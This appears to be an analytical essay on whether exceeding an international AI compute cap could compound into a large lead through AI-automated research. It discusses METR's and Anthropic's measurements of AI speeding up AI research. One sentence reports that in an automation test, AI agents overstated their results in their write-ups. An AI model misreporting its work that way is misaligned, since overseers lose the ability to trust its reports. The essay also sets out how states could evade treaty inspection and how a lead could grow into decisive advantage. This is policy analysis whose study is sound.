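# How a small compute advantage could compound through AI-automated research under a treaty cap

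## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The computing work this takes is called training compute, and it is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so several proposed international agreements on AI would cap training compute. As in earlier arms control, a cap raises the question of what a state would gain by exceeding it.

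On one view, even a small amount of compute above the cap could give a state a large advantage. A state with slightly more compute than its rivals gets a slightly better model, slightly earlier. If that model can do AI research, the state's research speeds up and its lead grows without any more chips. On the opposing view, rivals who obey the cap stay within months of the state that cheats, because ideas spread, experiments need chips, and a secret programme has to be small. Inspectors have to catch 20 percent breaches if a breach of that size can grow into dominance, but fairly loose inspection is acceptable if it can't.

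### Why a treaty would count compute

Compute is a stand-in for what governments would really like to limit, which is unsafe AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might allow development only after international approval of a safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe. They work with limits on training compute instead because the science of AI safety is too immature for them to say much about that ideal.

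Compute is an attractive thing to cap because inspectors can count it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier work takes thousands of them, and that their supply chain is concentrated. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert a stock into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The number of chips and the hours they run set an upper limit on the training they could have done. A data centre can therefore show that it complied by accounting for enough chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

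Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute, continues whether or not anyone buys more chips. Scher and colleagues put its historical pace at a factor of three a year, so a model that takes 900 units of compute today would take about 300 a year from now. Progress can also come in large jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was by itself worth a factor of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A state that keeps the same chips and triples the efficiency of its methods has tripled its effective compute. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Small breaches are a worry for the same reason, since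 a state that cheats with hardly any extra chips might still gain a lot of effective compute.

### Two kinds of cap and two kinds of breach

A cap can apply to one training run or to everything a state spends on developing AI.

The draft by Scher and colleagues caps the compute used in a single run (they suggest 10^24 FLOP). Such a cap needs rules about what counts as part of a run. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) counts any later fine-tuning towards a model's total. For a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a stronger one, he also counts the compute used to make the stronger model. He does not count trial models that developers train and then discard. Under such a limit, a laboratory could therefore run as many experiments as its chips allow, provided that no single model exceeds the cap. Aguirre also proposes a limit on how many operations per second a finished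 system may perform.

A cap on total development compute would cover the compute used for large training runs, small experiments and AI systems that work as researchers. *Plan A*, a scenario for a verified agreement between the United States and China, includes a variant with a similar cap. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, had objected that the main version of the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning chips that the rules keep away from research on stronger AI but that a state could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed. The variant would hold AI back mainly by limiting compute, with less emphasis on limiting algorithms, and *Plan A* suggests it would be easier to enforce.

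Cheating by the same percentage has different effects under these two caps. A state that exceeds a single-run limit by 50 percent gets one larger model, but its experiments and supply of AI researchers stay the same. A state that exceeds a limit on total compute by 50 percent can have 50 percent more of all three, which puts it in a much better position to speed up research.

The breaches also differ. In an overrun, a state uses modestly more compute than the cap allows, say 1.1 to 2 times the limit, but otherwise looks like its rivals, with a full staff and declared data centres. A hidden project is a secret project that runs on chips the state never declared. It may have far less compute than legal projects, but it follows none of the treaty's rules.

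Suppose legal developers together have 100 units of compute a year, and a treaty lets no single model use more than 1 unit. A hidden project with 3 units can train a model with three times the legal compute. For everything else, including the experiments that produce better algorithms, it has 3 percent as much compute as the legal developers. If the treaty instead limits each of two states to a total of 50 units, and the hidden project can use only its own chips, it has far less compute than either state, both for training a single model and for everything else. Its one remaining advantage is that it can ignore restrictions on research.

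Discussions of cheating tend to conflate these cases. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising *Plan A*, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may well be right, but it does not apply to a state that has 1.3 times its rivals' compute in data centres everyone knows about. The opposite error is to assume that a cheating state would have both the overrun's lead in compute and the hidden project's freedom from all rules. A state could try for both, but it would have to hide a programme larger than anyone else's.

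### The argument and the counterargument

Written out, the compounding argument has five premises:

1. Extra compute gives the cheat a better model than its rivals have, or an equally good one sooner.
2. That model speeds up research on algorithms.
3. The faster research gives a still better model on the same chips, which speeds up research again.
4. Rivals cannot copy the gains in time.
5. The resulting gap is worth having.

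The counterargument has an objection to each:

1. A small margin buys a small lead (at a threefold gain in efficiency per year, 10 percent more compute matches about one month of algorithmic progress), and a hidden project may start with less compute than its rivals, not more.
2. AI helps research less than its makers believe, or it helps the rivals' research nearly as much.
3. Experiments need chips, of which the cheat has few extra, and good ideas get harder to find.
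4. Publications, departing staff, spies and distillation carry the gains to the rivals.
5. A lead of some months leaves the others time to respond.

The research speed-up in the second premise is the number of times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. People often quote this number as the cheat's advantage, but the advantage depends on how the cheat's speed-up compares with its rivals', because they have AI researchers too. If the rivals' models make their research 3 times faster and the cheat's model makes its research 3.3 times faster, the cheat is moving 10 percent faster than they are.

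People also disagree about whether AI speeds up research much at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a compounding acceleration in the company's own work, but it also reports that human reviewers became the bottleneck once AI was writing most of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the first stage of a self-improvement loop, while others looking at the same facts see ordinary tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Some academics are blunter, such as Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whom Scientific American quotes on AI companies jumping on a "hype train".

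The compounding happens in the third premise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls its strongest form a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A cap on chips would produce such a fixed stock. Whether the loop accelerates or dies away depends on the returns to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

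In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson, who takes the explosion seriously, says limited compute is the strongest objection to it. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, says in the same article that automating the research effort alone would be useful but would not bring enormous progress. They disagree about whether clever AI systems can work around the compute shortage. Forethought argues that they can, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. A treaty violator would then be able to run more experiments as its algorithms improved, and the objection would weaken as the loop continued.

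The fifth premise depends on what counts as an advantage worth having. The most demanding standard is a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. RAND, the American research organisation, uses a lower standard, a decisive economic advantage, in which capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce each other and the leader's gap over its followers keeps widening. A government might well cheat for less than either. But a rival that learns of the breach may respond, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising AI developments could raise the odds of war between great powers.

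The argument needs all of its premises, so refuting one is enough to defeat it, but the consequences depend on which one fails. If the research loop dies out, the cheat keeps its small original lead, which doesn't grow. If rivals copy everything quickly, the loop can still run, and everyone accelerates together with the cheat slightly ahead. This second outcome preserves the balance of power but doesn't slow AI down, which is the treaty's purpose.

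### Time lead and capability gap

The leader in a race can be pulling away by one measure but not by another. The time lead is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference between their levels at the same moment.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates this with two cyclists on a steep hill, one some way behind the other. Suppose the follower is one minute behind. While both climb at 12 kilometres an hour, the gap is 200 metres. Once both are descending at 60 kilometres an hour, it is a full kilometre. The distance between them has grown fivefold, but the leader is still only one minute ahead. For the time lead to grow, the leader has to cover the same stretch of road faster than the follower does. A head start alone won't do that, but more compute at every stage might. Copying has the opposite effect, because it lets the follower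 cover ground faster than the leader did.

The claim that rivals stay within months is about the time lead, while the claim that the cheater pulls away is usually about the capability gap, so both can be true at once. In an example from Bostrom, an AI project takes twelve months to go from human level to strong superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to finish. A leader six months ahead finishes when its follower is at month six, still three months short of the crossover. The time lead has been six months throughout, and Bostrom thinks it would be decisive. If the transition took twenty years, the same lead would mean very little.

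### From Good to the treaty debates

The idea of the loop is much older than the dispute about treaties. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In a better-known 1965 statement, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design one better than itself. Good was writing about machines and humanity, and his argument doesn't include a rival project.

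Bostrom added a rival to the argument by asking how far behind the second project would be. He noted that imitation makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead, but thought this effect could weaken if the follower fell too far behind to absorb what the leader was doing. For evidence, he looked at six technology races of the twentieth century, mostly between the superpowers, and found lags from about one month (putting a person in space) to about sixty months (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). In his account, whether such lags matter depends on how fast AI moves from human level to far beyond it.

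In a 2014 comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. But he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes. In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a rebuttal to the claim, which he often heard, that it was unrealistic to expect a single project to pull far ahead of everyone else. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could win even without a sudden jump. He later found a serious flaw in one of his main arguments. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he acknowledged the flaw, offered a repaired version of the argument and revised his overall view.

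Treaty drafts also addressed the loop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, when its authors could find few concrete proposals. Two years later, Scher and colleagues gave automated research as a reason to stop early, because an AI that can do much of the work of AI development could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. They want the halt to come before such systems exist, so that the second premise never becomes true.

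In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The obstacle, it wrote, is the enormous incentive to defect quietly, "because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) treated the statement as an arms control proposal and complained that it never mentions China.

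Anthropic's remark is about a pause, when everyone else stands still and any progress puts a defector further ahead, even without a feedback loop. Under a cap, the others keep working with nearly as much compute and their own AI researchers, so a state that is 20 percent over the limit needs the loop to turn its margin into a large lead. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper with Alan Chan as first author, makes this claim more directly, warning that an intelligence explosion could turn "modest AI capability leads into decisive ones".

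## Turning extra compute into months of lead

A state that trains with 1.5 times its rivals' compute has a lead equal to the time they need to make up that factor, which could be weeks or years depending on how fast everyone is improving.

### From a ratio to a time lead

Suppose every developer's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. A rival that has one unit today will have G^t units after t years. A cheat with R times as much has R units today, so the rival reaches the cheat's present level when G^t = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time lead in years:

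t = ln R / ln G

In round numbers, if physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A 1.5-fold compute advantage then gives a lead of ln 1.5 / ln 12 = 0.16 years, or about two months. If a treaty freezes physical compute but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows only threefold a year and the same advantage gives a lead of 4.4 months. If the treaty also restricts research, so that algorithms improve by only 30 percent a year, the lead is about a year and a half.

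| Yearly growth in effective compute | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 12 (compute ×4, algorithms ×3) | 0.5 months | 2.0 months | 3.3 months |
| G = 3 (compute frozen) | 1.0 months | 4.4 months | 7.6 months |
| G = 1.3 (compute frozen, algorithms slowed) | 4.4 months | 18.5 months | 31.7 months |

The formula gives a one-year lead when R = G. With no treaty, the cheat needs twelve times its rivals' compute to get that lead. With chips frozen, it needs three times as much, and with research also restricted, only 30 percent more.

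So the more a treaty slows everyone down, the longer a given compute margin keeps a state ahead, which is a problem for treaty designers. If inspectors take six months to discover that a state has trained a model with 1.5 times the permitted compute, then at G = 12, rivals will have passed that model four months before the discovery. At G = 1.3, the cheating state will still be a year ahead. In a complete standstill, which is the case behind Anthropic's worry about a pause, ln G is zero and rivals never catch up.

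The formula gives only the head start, because it assumes both sides improve at the same rate. The compounding argument is that the side with more compute improves faster, so its lead grows.

### How fast things are moving now

The compute half of G is fairly well known. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. That pace may not last, because the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever.

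Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. The threefold rate that treaty drafts use comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho now estimates progress at around tenfold a year, including post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and carry out tasks. His 80 percent interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he says his answer might vary from day to day.

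The interval is wide because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used this method and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable. It can produce badly wrong estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which extrapolates to a 244-million-fold improvement in algorithms per year.

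Other evidence also suggests several-fold progress, but the exact rate is uncertain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test after the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. But the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that one of Ho's papers could overstate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, because it assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given date. Some of the measured gain appears only in larger training runs, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), so a cap might slow progress.

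The highest serious estimate comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold progress per year. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already familiar level of capability falls. A follower can reach that level through shortcuts, such as distillation, that would not take anyone past the frontier. The catch-up rate is arguably the right one for measuring a time lead, and it makes leads shorter.

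Compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve tenfold, so G is 50 today. If a treaty froze compute but did not restrict algorithms, G would be between 2 and 50.

| Situation | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, algorithms ×10 | 0.3 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Compute frozen, algorithms ×2 | 1.7 months | 7.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Compute frozen, algorithms ×10 | 0.5 months | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
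| Compute frozen, algorithms ×50 | 0.3 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 months |

On the central estimates, a 50 percent overrun gives a lead of about five weeks without a cap and nine weeks with compute frozen. Uncertainty about algorithms also widens the range of possible leads more when compute is frozen. Without a cap, the growth of compute keeps G high regardless of how fast algorithms improve, and the lead stays between about one month and two and a half. With compute frozen, the lead could be anywhere from five weeks to seven months.

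The low end deserves more weight than the table gives it, because a freeze on chips might itself slow algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model new algorithms as coming from experiments that take compute. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a software intelligence explosion. The assumption that would make a small compute margin worth the most calendar time is therefore also one under which the feedback loop from automated research dies out.

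A treaty would also have trouble getting G down to 1.3 by restricting research on new algorithms. Ho suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data, produced through careful filtering, synthetic text, and practice environments built for particular skills. The restrictions would leave most of that data work untouched.

All these rates may be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If loss falls in step with the logarithm of effective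 compute, ln G is now seven times what it was, and a 50 percent overrun without a cap gives a lead of five days. But G would then have risen from 50 to 50 to the seventh power, and nobody believes that effective compute is growing nearly a trillionfold a year. The test text may be part of the explanation, because it comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and a model could get better at predicting code simply because its training data contained more code.

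### A check against the United States and China

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. At G = 50, the formula gives a lead of just under seven months for that ratio, which is within the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead. This match suggests that the formula gets the order of magnitude right, but little more, because the ratio compares countries, whereas single companies train the models, and Chinese developers also learn from American ones.

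At the same rates, the capability gap would be small. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has been rising by 14 points a year. At G = 50, a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to about a tenth of a year's progress, or 1.5 points. For comparison, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 when it took first place in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A treaty that slows everyone would stretch the time lead, but the cheat's model would still be only about 1.5 points better.

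An overrun is also small compared with how much a fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, the same limit allows ten times as much effective compute after a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a treaty would have to keep lowering it. Lowering it two months late would give every signatory about the same gain that a cheat gets from a 50 percent overrun, though no signatory would gain a lead over another.

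### Bigger runs take longer

The formula assumes the cheat has already finished training its larger model. A cheat without extra chips can only use more compute by training for longer.

Suppose legal runs take four months and G is 12. Everyone starts on the same day, but the cheat trains for six months to get 1.5 times the compute. Its rivals can make up that difference with two months of ordinary progress, so a legal run that starts two months later produces an equally good model on the day the cheat finishes, and the cheat has no lead. If G is 3, the rivals need 4.4 months of progress before they start the equivalent run. That run ends after 8.4 months, which leaves the cheat 2.4 months ahead.

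A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date, on a fixed set of chips, has to choose between starting early to get more compute and starting late to get better methods. If the run lasts L years and methods improve by a factor of G each year, the logarithm of its effective compute is ln L − L ln G plus a constant, which is greatest when L = 1 / ln G. That is nearly five months at G = 12 and eleven months at G = 3, and training for longer makes the result worse. In practice, runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI considers runs of much more than a year unlikely (*Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*).

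This hardly matters under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, because 10,000 H100s can do that much work in about three days and a run 50% larger would take four or five. It matters a lot if the cap is high enough to allow runs that occupy a whole data centre for months.

Adding chips avoids the longer run, but the state has to acquire them first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. If that holds for small steps too, a 50 percent increase adds about two months. That happens to equal the lead the increase provides when compute is frozen and algorithms improve tenfold a year, so a cheating state that started building on the day the treaty took effect would roughly break even on its first model. A state that already owns idle chips avoids this delay.

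### Pretraining is only part of a model

Comparing developers' pretraining compute can also mislead because they have other ways to use compute. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Early reasoning models, which also use more compute on each answer, improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold gain in training efficiency would have.

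A ratio of 1.5 in pretraining is minor compared with gains of that size, and law-abiding rivals could make up for it in post-training unless the treaty counted that too. Pretraining loss also misses progress from post-training, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a state could fully obey a cap on pretraining and still start the research loop.

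### One run or the whole research budget

The ratio R also has to be calculated from the right total. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. In its hypothetical example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19 percent to serve customers. Capabilities R&D covers experiments, data generation, training stronger models and running the AI systems that help with this work.

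Suppose the main training run uses a tenth of that research compute. A state that makes the run 50 percent bigger increases its research compute by only 5 percent. With compute frozen and algorithms improving tenfold a year, the bigger run puts the state's next model two months ahead, while a 5 percent advantage in research compute gives a lead of about eight days. Suppose instead that a state exceeds a cap on total research compute by 10 percent and puts the whole excess into its main run. The run doubles in size and the resulting model is 3.6 months ahead, but the state has no more compute for experiments than anyone else.

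The second state's breach would seem alarming to an inspector who measures only the largest run but trivial to one who measures only total compute. The compounding argument depends on how much a better model helps when everything else about the research stays the same.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At G = 50, a state would gain six weeks from a 1.6-fold overrun, so the time Anthropic gave up is a fair stand-in for the time a cheating state would gain.

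The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he and his colleagues think the true figure is slightly higher.

The number is so small because Anthropic stopped only one part of its work. Its researchers can keep running experiments, post-training existing models and using those models as assistants. Whatever they discover in the meantime goes into the delayed run. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, six weeks of progress makes the January run about 1.3 times as efficient as a November run would have been. Larsen and colleagues describe the same effect as a weakness of limits on pretraining, because unused improvements accumulate and a company that later drops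 the limit can quickly return to near its old path.

The company does lose six weeks of help from the new model, but this may set its research back by only about three days. If the new model would make research 7 percent faster than the old one does, researchers without it would need 42 days to do what they could have done in roughly 39. The 7 percent is an assumption that reproduces the group's figure, not a measurement. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set the company back three weeks.

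Conversely, the estimate implies that a state that exceeds the cap would gain little if the extra compute brings forward only one pretraining run. It would have its model six weeks early but would reach dangerous capabilities only days early. An advantage that applies to every new model is worth more. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays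 are more than twice the wait, even though researchers always have a model that is only slightly behind the newest.

Cutting research compute has a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities R&D to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

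## How much AI now speeds up AI research

On the central estimates, a 50 percent overrun puts a state's best model about five weeks ahead of its rivals' at today's pace of progress. The lead can compound only if those five weeks of progress make the model a noticeably better researcher, and nobody has directly tested whether they do. The available measurements compare today's models with older ones or with no AI at all, and most come from Anthropic.

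### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

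The public part of the case rests on benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on its benchmarks. Public models are also nearing the limits of METR's own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills that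 matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but they think other factors played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Better training methods nearly doubled the speed of progress then, so a doubling now doesn't by itself prove that AI is doing the research.

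In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR attributes too much of that acceleration to AI. When a company's researchers get more done, it has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments, separate from those that train the final model. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, but 45 percent of the gain (in logarithms) comes from the chips. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, a state under a cap on total compute would get a smaller speedup from the same models than Anthropic has, because it couldn't add the chips.

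Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress. They can see the benchmark scores but little of METR's reasoning for crediting AI with 80 percent.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, also formally defines dramatic acceleration. The company reaches this threshold when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

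Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just below two times, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. By November, the company was writing in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in its review.

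Google is either further from its own thresholds or has set them higher. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither of Google's two thresholds for AI research as reached.

For a treaty negotiator, the important point is that the estimates put the research speed-up well above 1, not whether it is 1.9 or 2. Few people expected this so soon. Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the second premise of the compounding argument, that AI speeds up research on algorithms, is probably already true at one company.

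### Working back to the researchers

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra reaches this conclusion in three steps.

The growth of training compute has not accelerated, so all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve tenfold. In logarithms, the year's progress is ln 5 + ln 10 = 1.6 + 2.3 = 3.9. Twice that progress is 7.8. Compute still contributes 1.6, so algorithms have to contribute 6.2, which is 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up AI caused.

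Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that everything a researcher does, including thinking and reading, would have to go roughly 10 times faster, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. That speedup would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would have to coordinate with each other.

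Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial with models from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR's February 2026 progress report suggests that newer models do speed programmers up, but by then so many of them preferred to work with AI that METR could no longer run the same trial reliably. In METR's May 2026 survey, the typical respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. That month METR also criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

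Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is an earlier, more sceptical look at such claims. Mythos is the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost their AI tools but could do four hours of work in every hour. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Cotra's estimate for the autumn is more than twice as high.

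Better models speed up researchers, who then build better models sooner. If this compounds, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. But whether it compounds depends on the returns to research, which can't be inferred from a doubling of pace. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that.

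### When AI works alone

AI has done much worse in tests where no human steers the research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent something as good as a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models came closer, but they already knew about the method.

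Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the two case studies, argues that most benchmarks miss this weakness because they include only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

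The sample is small (one training method and two papers), and people who have just spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But METR's staff found something similar inside Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and researchers described only "signs of life".

AI does a lot of Anthropic's routine work with little help. According to an August 2026 figure, AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal research and development work under only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

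### Task speed, share of work and pace of progress

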